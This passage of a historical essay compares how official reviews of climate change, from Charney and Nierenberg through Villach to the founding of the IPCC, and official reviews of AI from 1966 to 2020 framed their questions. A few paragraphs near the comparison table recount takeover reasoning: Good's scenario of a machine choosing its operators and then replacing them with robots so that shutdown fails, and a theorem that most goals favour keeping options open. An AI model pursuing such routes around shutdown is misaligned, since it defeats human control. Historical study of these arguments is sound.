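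Their main evidence comes from comparing the synthesis with the chapters. They found that the physical scientists described serious changes while the economists played them down, and that the synthesis presented the more comfortable view wherever the facts were uncertain. Schelling, for instance, assumed that the changes lay "beyond the lifetimes of contemporary decision-makers". They also cited a 1978 memo in which Nierenberg compared carbon dioxide with other disturbances people had dealt with, and noted that he had served on Ronald Reagan's transition team. Alvin Weinberg, who reviewed the draft, had complained that the whole report gave an impression of "let's cool it".

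Nierenberg's son, daughter and son-in-law replied two years later. They had an obvious interest in the outcome, but they had gone through the committee's minutes and letters, and much of what they found is hard to dismiss.

Suomi had picked Nierenberg in October 1979, a year before Reagan's election. Congress had asked about the social effects of rising carbon dioxide, so the committee included economists. The 1978 memo was about how hard it is to forecast the climate, not how much the warming would matter. The preference for the lower part of the temperature range came from Weller's panel. Weinberg, a reviewer and lifelong promoter of nuclear power, wanted the committee to recommend it. Another reviewer complained that the draft was not reassuring enough. Nierenberg and colleagues count only these two as dissenters among more than twenty reviewers.

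John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, told Oreskes in 2007 that he would never have let the report go forward over a member's explicit objection. "People of this caliber are not easily cowed," he wrote. Shortly after the report's publication, he had joked to Nierenberg that there was "no interesting hate mail". The reply could not show how the text changed in response to the reviewers, because the exact draft they saw and the committee's answer to them could not be found.

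Oreskes and her co-authors credited Nierenberg with a remark in the JASON report that warming "will not necessarily lead to improved living conditions everywhere", which can sound as if warming would improve conditions in most places. Nierenberg's family thought MacDonald was more likely to have written it. They are probably right, because the overview that MacDonald and his colleagues published under MacDonald's name alone contains almost the same sentence.

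The family has much the better case on whether the committee agreed to what it signed. There is also little sign of the consensus for action that Nierenberg supposedly betrayed. JASON had advised against far-reaching measures, Charney's group gave no policy advice, and Schelling's group thought there was time. Even the EPA's report concluded that only a ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would do much good, and that no government could realistically impose one. Nierenberg later helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which from 1989 publicly disputed the dangers of warming. That may explain why historians were suspicious of his earlier work, but it is poor evidence about what he did in 1983.

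The synthesis's reassuring conclusions were only partly justified. It was right about emissions. JASON had expected carbon dioxide to double by 2035, but the air now holds about 430 ppm and gains two or three a year, so it will be nowhere near a doubling by then. The synthesis was probably wrong to favour the lower part of the temperature range. Weller's panel had reasoned that if the air held well under 300 ppm before industrialisation, people had already added a lot of carbon dioxide, and the small warming so far implied a sensitivity below about 3°C. This reasoning was valid only if nothing else was affecting the temperature. Ice cores later confirmed the low starting point, at about 280 ppm, but soot-free haze from burning coal and oil had been reflecting sunlight and hiding part of the warming.

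The more lasting objection is that the committee made a judgement that was not scientific. In March 1982 it agreed that "talk about mitigation is premature". Whether it is premature depends on how much people today should give up for future generations, and on what else they might do with the money. Expertise in radiation or ice sheets does not help much with either question. Yet this opinion reached the public under the same name as the radiation calculations, and the *New York Times* printed the executive summary almost in full.

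### What the Academy's name could do

The Academy's authority was most useful in 1979, on the narrow question of whether carbon dioxide would warm the climate. JASON had estimated a similar amount of warming three months before the Charney report but had not convinced the specialists. After the report, officials could still argue that warming was remote or that people would cope, but it was much harder to claim that experts doubted it would happen.

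In 1983 the Academy's report made it respectable to wait. A sharper report probably would not have changed American policy, since the Reagan administration had tried to stop paying for Keeling's measurements two years earlier. But officials who wanted to do nothing could now cite the Academy instead of defending the choice themselves. They could do so because Congress had asked a very broad question, which drew the committee into giving advice on timing and cost. The question a review is asked to answer matters at least as much as the experts who answer it. Governments that ordered reviews of AI in these years mostly wanted to know whether the research was worth paying for.

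None of these groups was an institution. Charney's group disbanded after five days of meetings and some follow-up discussions, and Nierenberg's committee finished its work when it delivered its report. By 1979 the climate warning had all four supports, including an official assessment that nobody had seriously faulted. Governments still took another nine years to found a standing assessment body, which suggests that the four supports were not enough to produce one quickly.

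## What official reviews asked about machine intelligence, 1966 to 2016

Machine intelligence did receive official assessments. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed one branch of it in 1966, thirteen years before the Academy's Charney group met at Woods Hole, and officials acted on that advice much faster than they acted on Charney's. Over the next fifty years, a British research council, the main professional society for AI and the White House each produced a review. The 1966 and 1973 reviews were about whether the research deserved its funding. The 2009 and 2016 reviews considered the old warning about machine intelligence but set it aside.

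### Machines that translate Russian

By 1963 the US Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had been paying for machine translation for about a decade. That October the foundation's director asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise all three. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it, and its members included linguists and computer scientists.

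In the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), Pierce's committee held that an agency could support research on language processing by computer if the research was intellectually challenging and relevant to the agency's mission, or if it would soon cut costs, improve performance or meet an operational need. The agencies had mostly paid for practical results, so the committee looked for evidence of them.

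- **Quality.** Readers of unedited machine translations in physics were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. One program turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets".
- **Cost.** The Air Force's machine translations, which people had to correct, cost $36 per thousand Russian words. A government office that hired freelance translators charged $16 per thousand English words. A Russian text usually gets longer in English, so the gap was smaller than it looks, but the freelancers were also faster and better.
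- **Need.** That office had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years, compared with $13 million a year on translation itself. The committee wrote that no useful machine translation of general scientific text was "in immediate prospect".

Pierce had also asked Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, about the longer run. Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would come some day, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon people would have the knowledge it required. He had written elsewhere that a machine would have to "understand" what it was translating. Nobody had asked the committee to consider what else a machine that understood physics papers might do, and it did not discuss the question.

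The Academy worried that officials would overreact. Its published report opens with a letter saying that Pierce had added a request for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the wider study of language with computers. Officials still sharply cut funding for machine translation. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on it, and according to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, the National Science Foundation then ignored it until 1985. Hutchins (1996) notes that most funded research on language processing at the time was full-scale machine translation, so a verdict on that one application affected most of the field.

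### Lighthill's two months

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the Edinburgh group wanted an American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, commissioned a survey from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the survey was meant to help the council decide on requests for support. Flowers deliberately chose an outsider, and Lighthill wrote that his survey showed how AI looks "to a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to researchers.

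The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey and four replies. Lighthill thought that advanced automation and computer models of the brain had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He was much more critical of the general work between them, which he labelled "building robots" and which included programs for chess and common-sense problems. He wrote that the general-purpose problem solver, the field's great goal, "seems as remote as ever".

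Lighthill's main reason for doubt was the combinatorial explosion. When a program solves a problem by trying possibilities, each further step multiplies the number of paths it must consider. With 30 options a step, six steps give 729 million paths and eight give 656 billion, so a computer a hundred times faster looks less than two steps further ahead. Programmers could supply human knowledge about which paths to ignore, but Lighthill argued that the intelligence was then theirs. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that researchers had known this for years and that the point of the work was to learn how to build such knowledge into programs. He also thought Lighthill's doubts about large systems were almost "an act of faith", because nobody could yet know how far the methods would go.

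Lighthill did come across the premise of the machine-intelligence warning. Scientists he respected had written to him about "awe-inspiring possibilities" if machines became more intelligent than people by 2000. He treated this as another inflated forecast, to be compared with earlier ones that had failed, and judged speculation about anything beyond the end of the century "too uncertain to justify mentioning". His list of sources includes I. J. Good, so Lighthill may well have known about Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. But he had not spoken to everyone on the list. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill had only read the leading Americans on it and never asked for their opinions.

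Michie could have raised the subject, since his 1972 poll had asked computer scientists about the risk of a takeover by machines. But his reply to Lighthill is about programming languages, theorems and the need for that American computer. A researcher defending his grant has no obvious reason to say that the work might be dangerous if it succeeds.

The report's later editors describe a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Together with the cuts in machine translation, this shows that officials took reviews of AI seriously, but there was no official assessment of its risk.

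### The society that reviewed itself

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, commissioned the next review from a panel of leading AI researchers, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell.

Their terms of reference came close to the question Good had wanted someone to discuss. AAAI asked them to consider the prospect that computers would match or surpass human intelligence, and to address the challenges for society "in light of these potential successes". But AAAI also wanted a report on the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties, which meant judging whether the worry was justified rather than working out what to do if computers did match human intelligence.

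The panel mostly did the second task. Its interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group working on these topics suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The report gives no figure for that likelihood and hardly any argument for it. The closest it comes to a reason is that the field's own scientists found its pace somewhat disappointing. The panel met at Asilomar partly in honour of the biologists who met there in 1975, but the chairs stressed that the biologists, unlike the panel, had faced an urgent problem.

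Some members recommended defining "intelligence explosion" more clearly and doing technical work on how likely each version was and what it would lead to. The panel also favoured research on how to check the full range of behaviour of complex systems. It had therefore noticed what was missing from Good's argument but left others to supply it.

Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that there had been "no high urgency", and that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. He said a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machines were starting to see. A comment printed with the 2012 reprint of Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* contrasted the subject with climate change. It argued that "no one need cry in the wilderness" about it, because more people would join in over time, "mostly for happy reasons".

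Horvitz (2014) traces the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a programme of periodic reviews at Stanford, back to the panel. The programme is planned to run for a century, so it arguably counts as an institution in the sense used here, though no government had asked for it.

### "Little impact on current policy"

In May 2016 the White House announced a series of public workshops on AI and set up a subcommittee of officials to study it. The officials set out to survey the state of AI, its uses, and the questions it raised for society and public policy. They held five workshops, received 161 responses to a request for information, and published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that October.

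Unlike Lighthill, they described the warning in full, including the possibility that humans would end up "extinct at worst", but they concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". General AI here means a system at least as capable as a person across the range of mental tasks. The council gave two reasons.

The first was distance. The cover letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. But the council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Both can be right only if nearly all of that probability falls between 2036 and 2040. The officials called the survey's predictions highly uncertain and cited a finding that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead are rarely more accurate than a coin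 flip. That finding is as good a reason to doubt the cover letter's forecast as the survey's.

The second was that the right policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. Governments should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems they already had, and pay for some research on longer-term ones. The argument is clever because, if it holds, officials need not decide who is right about superintelligence. It holds for some research, such as work on making systems do what their users intend, but is weaker on oversight. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, by a writer who had called for democratic control of AI in a 2002 book, objected that underestimating the technology had led to weak recommendations on transparency. A government would want to see what the leading companies were building if it feared losing control of machines,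 but would not need to if it worried only about privacy or driverless cars.

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects some of the responses. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, had a side in the argument, but its selection includes plenty of opponents. The AI association wrote that most AI researchers were "skeptical" about superintelligence, though it also asked for a discipline of AI safety engineering. A respondent from Boeing thought general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, argued that "in the absence of any quantifiable risk" officials should avoid alarming language. No other statement in these reviews says as directly that the lack of a risk estimate weakened the warning, but Hagemann was only one respondent, and the council did not use his argument.

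President Barack Obama expected there would be time. He told *Wired* that if general AI was decades off, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". Schelling's group had felt the same about carbon dioxide in 1980. Wiener would presumably have replied to both that people may not understand what they see until it is too late. The council did ask researchers which milestones would show that general AI was getting closer. One answer was a single method that could do work that had previously needed several. Large language models arguably reached that milestone within about six years.

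The council assigned its subcommittee to watch for such milestones. It also published a plan for federal AI research alongside the report, three months before the administration left office.

### What a conditional question would have needed

| Review | Who asked | What they asked | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | Three US agencies that funded it | Should we keep paying for this? | Academy committee |
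| Lighthill, 1973 | Britain's research council | Which AI work deserves grants? | One mathematician from outside the field |
| Charney, 1979 | White House science office | If carbon dioxide rises, what happens to the climate? | Nine specialists |
| AI association, 2009 | The association's president | What might advanced AI do to society, and are the fears justified? | AI researchers |
| White House, 2016 | White House science office | What does AI mean for public policy? | Officials, after public consultation |

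Charney's group could take the rise in carbon dioxide as given and leave its timing to others. Pierce and Lighthill had to consider timing, because an agency deciding on next year's grants needs to know whether the research will produce useful results soon. The difference came from the questions they were given and had little to do with how careful they were. In 1979 the US government was also considering a technology, liquid fuel from coal, and a review of whether that fuel worked and was worth its price could have missed the warming. Somebody asked separately about the side effects, which nobody did for AI in 1966 or 1973.

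Flowers did not ask what would follow if machines reached human ability, though a few people had already started on an answer. According to lukeprog, a writer named Cade argued in 1966 that if governments restricted what a superhuman machine knew, its advice would be worse, and if they didn't, they would in effect hand over control of the country. In 1970 Good explained why turning off the power might not work. The machine could recommend older men who were not afraid of losing their jobs as its operators, and later replace them with robots.

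In 1973, Good and Michie, working with an economist and someone who understood the command of nuclear weapons, could probably have written a sensible list of the ways control might fail. They could not have quantified the risks and, unlike Charney's group, they had no models to compare, so an official who doubted the list would have had only their judgment to rely on.

One mathematical result was arguably within reach, though. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open. The theorem concerns a type of decision problem studied since the 1950s, and proving it requires no powerful computer. Someone could in principle have proved it for Lighthill, and more easily for the 2009 panel, whose members knew that mathematics well. It would not have shown how a real machine would behave, but it would have given reviewers something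 to check besides one another's intuitions.

### Were the reviewers simply right?

The obvious defence of all four reviews is that the machines were weak. Officials have limited money and attention, and a program that confuses guinea pigs with piglets poses no imminent threat. On this view, officials were right to give the risk low priority, and it is a mistake to blame a failure of credibility.

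The 1966 and 1973 reviews were mostly right in their forecasts. The 2016 White House report notes that machine translation had become usable only in the previous few years, so Pierce's committee was right in 1966 about the immediate future and for decades afterwards. Lighthill reported in 1973 that students of the field did not expect general systems with large stores of knowledge in the twentieth century, and none appeared. Neither review considered the warning about machine intelligence, so neither is evidence that officials heard it and disbelieved it.

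But a council can spend a week discussing a danger without deciding to fund work on it. Good granted that the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine might be small, but thought the consequences large enough to justify a discussion. Such a discussion would have required few people and little time. Charney's nine-member group needed five days, and Lighthill completed his survey alone in two months. The best reply to Good is that many unlikely inventions would be momentous if they worked, and a council cannot review them all. In 1973 the council had no good way to tell whether this one deserved a week's discussion more than the others did.

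The defence is weaker for the 2009 panel, which had brought together the right people to consider the subject. Its members could have stayed sceptical about when machine intelligence would arrive and still worked through the consequences. Instead, they recommended reassuring the public before anyone had done the research that some of them thought necessary.

By 2016, the US National Science and Technology Council knew that progress since 2010 had surprised the experts. On one test of image recognition, the best program's error rate had fallen from 26% to 3.5% in four years, below the human rate of 5%. The cover letter to the council's report said machines were very unlikely to match humans' broad intelligence within 20 years. That forecast runs until 2036, but by 2026 models were completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two working days. Officials who expected several decades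 of notice had less reason to build institutions in 2016.

The field's boasts made the warning harder to believe. The White House report notes that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years. Both the boasts and the warning depended on the premise that very capable machines were coming, so every failed promise also made the warning less credible. Arrhenius and Callendar didn't have this problem, because nobody had raised money by promising that the Earth would warm by a certain date.

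## From the Villach conference to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Most official reviews of carbon dioxide or AI ended once they had produced a report. The IPCC, founded nine years after Charney's group met, has lasted much longer, partly because its members are governments.

In an international assessment, experts from several countries review the evidence and speak only for themselves, whereas the members of an intergovernmental assessment are states. Governments nominate scientists to write the report, so scientific merit is not necessarily the main reason for choosing an author, as *Origin and Design* points out. Governments also send delegates, who decide what the report should cover and accept or reject the result. In the IPCC, delegates approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, though not the long chapters behind them.

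For most of the 1980s, climate scientists relied on independent experts, before governments formed a panel of their own. Independent experts can agree on a bold statement within a week, but governments are free to ignore it. Governments cannot easily dismiss a statement that their own delegates negotiated, though those delegates may argue all night over one sentence.

### Villach in 1980 and 1985

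Three organisations sponsored the early international assessments: the WMO, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. In 1980 they brought scientists to Villach, Austria, to assess the carbon dioxide problem. The group thought that the possible effects were serious enough to justify an international research programme, but that the science was too uncertain for a plan to manage carbon dioxide. Connect4Climate (2018) recounts that Bolin, who chaired the meeting, discussed the need for something bigger with other participants on the train home. He wanted an analysis "wider in scope, greater in depth and more international".

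From 1982 a team in Stockholm prepared an assessment, funded mostly by UNEP. In October 1985, 89 participants from 29 countries met at Villach to discuss it. They warned in their statement that the first half of the 21st century could bring a rise in global temperature "greater than any in man's history". People were planning dams, farms and coastal defences on the assumption that the past climate was a reliable guide to the future, which the participants called "no longer a good assumption". They also said that government policies on energy and fossil fuels could profoundly affect how far and how fast the Earth warmed. They asked the three sponsors to set up a small task force, arrange regular assessments and, if necessary, start considering a global treaty.

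AIP calls the Villach conference a historic turning point. But Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared the conference's findings with those of earlier assessments and concluded that the science had hardly changed.

| Assessment | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Charney's group, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | None on policy |
| Villach, 1980 | 1.5–4.5°C | Research; too early for a plan to manage carbon dioxide |
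| US National Academy, 1983 | 1.5–4.5°C, probably in the lower part | Research; no immediate change in fuels |
| Stockholm team, for Villach 1985 | 1.5–5.5°C | Data on the other greenhouse gases too poor for decisions on limiting them |
| Villach, 1985 | 1.5–4.5°C | Take warming into account in policy; consider a treaty |

The Stockholm team expected carbon dioxide levels to double between about 2050 and some time after 2100, a little later than the 1980 conference and the National Academy had projected. Better methods had made scientists more confident in the earlier estimates without changing them much.

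Scientists now put more emphasis on other greenhouse gases, including methane, nitrous oxide and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. The Stockholm team estimated that these would add about half as much warming as carbon dioxide. Under Myhre's later formula, doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level of 280 ppm to 560 ppm adds 3.7 watts per square metre. If other gases supply a third of that, carbon dioxide has to reach only about 444 ppm for the same total effect. A 1983 meeting at Villach had projected about 440 ppm for 2025. The equivalent of a doubling could therefore arrive by about 2030, decades earlier than people had expected.

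Scientists had been publishing on the other gases since 1975, and the Academy's 1983 report had discussed them, so this was not a discovery either. But the idea was new to many people at Villach, and James Bruce, the Canadian official who chaired the conference, remembered it as "the biggest buzz" of the meeting. Its main effect was to make the problem urgent. Bolin and Eriksson had similarly made the danger appear closer in 1959 by assuming that emissions would grow. Franz observes that debates after Villach went back to carbon dioxide and fossil fuels, and that no coalition of cattle ranchers or rice farmers ever formed to argue about methane.

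The make-up of the group mattered too. The American assessments were accountable to Congress or to a government agency, whereas the scientists at Villach attended in a personal capacity, and the organisers asked them to set national policy aside. Many were biologists, engineers or government scientists with practical work to do, rather than climate specialists. An official from the province of Alberta had asked Bruce whether it was "throwing good money after bad" to rescue drought-stricken farms, a question that could not wait for a perfect model of clouds.

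The participants also had a new reason to think governments might cooperate. In 1983 the Academy's report had listed the ozone layer among the problems on which even modest international progress takes decades. But in March 1985 countries adopted a convention to protect it. Thomas Malone, an American meteorologist who had urged "caution not panic" in testimony to Congress the year before, told the conference that he had changed his mind and thought it was time to begin "the long, tedious and sensitive task of framing a CONVENTION" on greenhouse gases.

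Franz relied partly on interviews from more than a decade later, so it is hard to say which of these changes mattered most. But her comparison of the numbers is convincing. The estimate of warming stayed the same between 1979 and 1985 while the advice changed from doing research to considering a treaty, which counts against the idea that governments were waiting for better science.

### The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases

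According to AIP, the press took no notice of the 1985 Villach conference. It got more attention in the United States because Department of Energy officials, who had wanted a weaker statement, complained loudly about it at home. A United Nations commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland also based its account of climate change almost entirely on Villach. The commission's report came out in 1987, when Brundtland was Norway's prime minister, and sold widely.

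The three sponsors set up the task force in 1986 as the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. A WMO official's notice, *Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases Established Jointly by WMO, UNEP, and ICSU*, names seven members, including Bolin and Manabe, and describes their first meeting in Geneva on 1 and 2 July. The group was to review new studies every two years and periodically assess how fast the gases were building up and what effect they had. It suggested using energy more efficiently and replacing CFCs where substitutes existed.

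On paper, the group was a standing assessment body, set up two years before the IPCC. But *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes serious flaws. The group did not have to report to the governing bodies of its three sponsors, let alone to governments, and one observer compared its members to private consultants. Bolin told Agrawala that it had "no money and no muscle". Because it had no budget, it does not count as an institution in the sense used here.

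Experts who were more activist used the group's name to take action. Gordon Goodman, a member who ran an environmental institute in Stockholm, raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in the autumn of 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy. He organised them with Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, and the ecologist George Woodwell. The participants proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade, based mainly on how fast tree species can spread to follow a changing climate. They calculated that this could mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by as much as two-thirds.

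Agrawala objects that ecosystems differ too much for a single limit, and that scientists have no special authority to say how much warming is tolerable. The second objection also applies to Nierenberg's committee, which had decided in 1982 that talk of cutting emissions was premature. The committee and the group that set the Bellagio target both went beyond the physics and reached opposite conclusions, but only the committee's suited the American government.

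### Why governments wanted their own panel

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian biologist who directed UNEP, wanted to follow the ozone convention with one on climate. After the 1985 conference he wrote to George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, urging the United States to act. In *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, Hecht and Tirpak trace the IPCC to a subsequent argument within the board that coordinated American climate policy. Both were officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they wrote this account, and Hecht had helped draft one of the proposals for the panel.

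American officials disagreed about almost everything:

- **The Department of Energy** rejected the Villach report because government officials had not written it. Agrawala suspects that rivalry played a part, since the department had been preparing its own assessment, had competed for some of the same scientists, and had tried without much success to promote its work at Villach.
- **The EPA and the State Department** supported a convention, but thought that governments should first settle the scientific disputes together. A joint assessment had helped to build agreement on ozone.
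- **Most of the other agencies, and the White House,** considered the evidence too incomplete to justify expensive measures.

They compromised on an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The Department of Energy would get official experts, the EPA and the State Department would get a step towards a treaty, and the sceptics would get a delay. Hecht and Tirpak report that some agencies clearly saw the assessment as a way to "buy time".

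Several agencies supported the panel because they found the case for action unconvincing, which fits poorly with the explanation that officials act on a distant risk only when non-experts find it credible. The warning had to be credible enough that they could not ignore Tolba's letter, but beyond that, officials who doubted it had as much reason to set up an assessment body as those who believed it. Nobody was pressing Washington for a treaty on intelligent machines, so sceptical officials had no need to propose a study instead.

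The American government also wanted some control over what came next. Tolba had offended several of its Latin American allies during the ozone talks, and Washington did not want him to run climate policy in the same way. This was one reason for making the WMO a joint sponsor. *Origin and Design* adds that no political body was negotiating on climate in 1988, so any discussion of emissions limits was likely to happen in the new panel, where the United States could influence it.

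Other governments had their own reasons to take part, because limiting carbon dioxide would affect every country's energy supply, whereas CFCs were a small part of any economy. Peter Usher, who had advised Tolba on ozone, told Agrawala that "climate change was born in politics", while ozone became political later.

When the climatologist Stephen Schneider doubted that another assessment was worth the effort, Bolin replied that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" he asked. He had a point, since most of the experts at Villach in 1985 had come from rich countries. But the desire for trust is hard to separate from the desire for control, because a government will ask to take part whether it wants to trust the report or weaken it.

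The Americans could take their idea to the WMO's congress, which met in May 1987 with nearly every government represented. Early the next month the WMO's executive council asked its secretary-general to work with UNEP on an intergovernmental mechanism to assess the "magnitude, impact and potential timing" of climate change. American officials then drafted several designs. One came from Bo Döös, a Swedish meteorologist who had worked with an intergovernmental panel on a global weather experiment in the 1970s. The US government never formally submitted the final proposal, partly because its representative at the WMO resisted it. The WMO took it over, made slight changes and, on 25 March 1988, invited governments to join.

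### Hansen, Toronto and the hot summer

The panel is often associated with the summer of 1988, when heat and drought struck much of the United States. On 23 June James Hansen, whose NASA team had built one of the models that Charney's group reviewed, testified to a Senate committee. By Hecht and Tirpak's summary, he was 99% certain that greenhouse gases, rather than chance, had caused the unusual warmth of the 1980s. His claim went well beyond that of the scientists at Villach, who had said that the warming fitted the theory but that nobody could rigorously attribute it to the gases alone. Even in 1990 the IPCC expected to need about another decade to be confident of the cause.

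Four days later the Canadian government opened a conference on the changing atmosphere in Toronto. So many reporters came that the organisers had to add press rooms. Only 73 of the 341 delegates were physical scientists, according to the proceedings, WMO's *The Changing Atmosphere* (1988), although AIP describes the meeting as dominated by scientific experts. The others included 138 politicians, ambassadors, officials and policy or legal advisers, 50 environmental activists, and 50 people from industry and energy. The delegates came from 46 countries, but 204 of them were from North America.

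The conference called on the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions to about 20% below their 1988 level by 2005. Franz found several accounts of the figure's origin. Members of the energy group calculated that better efficiency could provide half the cut and cleaner energy the other half. Some participants thought that environmental groups had pushed the target through, and others saw it as a compromise between scientists who wanted a cut of about 60% and governments that wanted almost none. The figure did not come from the climate calculations, since the Bellagio group had concluded that keeping warming to a tolerable rate might require a cut about three times as large.

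Oppenheimer wrote in 1989 that the Bellagio workshop had shaped the Toronto conference's recommendations, and that the conference gave impetus to the IPCC. Agrawala's dates show that neither meeting can explain the original decision, because the WMO's council asked for the panel a few months before the 1987 workshops and a year before the Toronto conference, Hansen's testimony and the heat of 1988. Public alarm may still have affected what the panel became. In March 1988 the WMO's secretary-general wanted it to be small enough to work effectively, and a small panel might have attracted little notice in a cooler year.

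The IPCC held its first session in Geneva from 9 to 11 November 1988 and elected Bolin as chairman. At Tolba's suggestion, it formed three working groups. Britain led the group on science, the Soviet Union the group on impacts, and the United States the group on possible responses. The American science agencies had wanted their country to lead the science group, but the State Department and the EPA preferred the responses group and prevailed.

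Getting the global representation that Bolin wanted took longer. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations, attended the first session. That number rose to 48 by 1990 and 98 by 1995, partly because the panel paid for travel. In 1989 it spent about $254,000 on 85 trips by experts from developing countries.

### A victory for the warnings or a way to slow them down

One reading of this history is that the scientists at Villach asked for regular assessments, Tolba pressed their case, and three years later governments founded a panel to provide them. The other is that the American government saw independent scientists moving towards targets and a treaty, and replaced them with a slower body it could influence.

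People who were involved support the less flattering reading. In *How the IPCC Got Started*, Oppenheimer reports that William Nitze, a State Department official, later wrote to him that one American motive was to stop Oppenheimer and his fellow activists from controlling the policy agenda. Oppenheimer suspects that the Reagan administration expected most scientists to take years to reach a conclusion and then to state it obscurely. He has an obvious reason to favor an account in which his own campaign alarmed the US government, and his view of what the administration expected is a guess. But Hecht and Tirpak's remark about buying time supports the general picture.

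According to *Origin and Design*, the United States reportedly used its chairmanship of the panel's response group to show that its domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent. AIP calls the rule that every government must agree a deliberate "recipe for paralysis", but that is harder to establish. Agrawala found that the founders had not discussed how to organise peer review, and the panel formally adopted line-by-line approval of its summaries only in June 1993. Governments had approved the first summaries too, but the procedure looks more like improvisation than a deliberate attempt to paralyse the panel.

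Anyone who wanted the panel to be paralyzed nearly got their wish. The session that approved its first report, in Sweden in August 1990, ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates crowded on the podium shouting at one another. The report projected that if emissions continued as usual, the world would warm by about 3°C before the end of the 21st century, faster than at any time in the past 10,000 years. Hecht and Tirpak, who had watched some of their colleagues try to buy time, write that the report triggered the treaty process.

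Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the treaty talks until 1993, gave Agrawala the best evidence for the more favourable reading. He said the panel's intergovernmental form had educated many government bureaucrats about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate, and that the 1992 climate convention would "definitely not" have been possible without it. Agrawala presents Ripert as having no stake in the panel, which is a little generous, since Ripert had chaired one of its committees and Agrawala had worked for the panel in 1994 and 1995. But Ripert's explanation is plausible, because an official who has to approve a sentence about sea level needs to understand it first.

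A suspicious government also had less control over the delegates than it might have wanted. AIP notes that nearly all of them were scientists, even if a small country had to send someone from its weather service, and that their colleagues expected them to give credible reasons for any objection. Agrawala suggests that the sponsors' disagreements also protected the panel. Since no single government or agency could run it, they all had to accept a respected independent scientist as chairman, and his presence attracted others.

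The two readings are compatible, because one is mainly about why governments founded the panel and the other about what it did. Good evidence suggests that some American officials wanted delay, but the delay they got was probably short. Agrawala thinks the science in 1985 was at least as strong as the science behind the ozone convention, but no group of influential governments was ready to push for a climate treaty, as one had for an ozone treaty. Without the panel, Tolba might have called for a convention and found few governments willing to sign. Treaty talks began a little over two years after the panel's first session.

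The IPCC probably did more to restrain what scientists could recommend in an official role. The Bellagio workshop had proposed a limit on the rate of warming, and the Toronto conference had proposed a cut in emissions. The IPCC avoids recommending policies, and its managers have defended this as the only way to keep its scientific credibility. The Bellagio target had appeared under the name of the Advisory Group, which met for the last time in 1990. A government that disliked the Toronto target could then accept all of the IPCC's scientific findings and still refuse to set its own target.

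## International assessment bodies for AI since 2018

In 2018, almost thirty years after the IPCC was founded, France and Canada set out to create a similar body for AI. French president Emmanuel Macron suggested the idea in March, and in December the two governments published a mandate for an International Panel on AI. They wanted experts to advise on subjects such as privacy, the future of work, human rights and public trust, but did not include losing control of AI systems among the themes.

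The United States was the only G7 member that refused to join the panel France and Canada had proposed. Its officials thought the panel would duplicate work at the OECD and might lead to rules that slowed companies down. France and Canada made concessions on the design, and the Americans joined in May 2020, presenting the new body partly as a way for democracies to counter China. The Global Partnership on AI opened the next month with 14 countries and the European Union. Its working groups ran projects on data, jobs and responsible use, but it never published regular reviews of the state of knowledge, which are the IPCC's main job. In 2024 the OECD merged the partnership with its own AI work.

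In 1987, Tolba's push for a climate treaty gave wary American officials a reason to propose the IPCC. In 2019, nobody was close to negotiating a treaty on AI, so the United States could get most of what it wanted by staying out.

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

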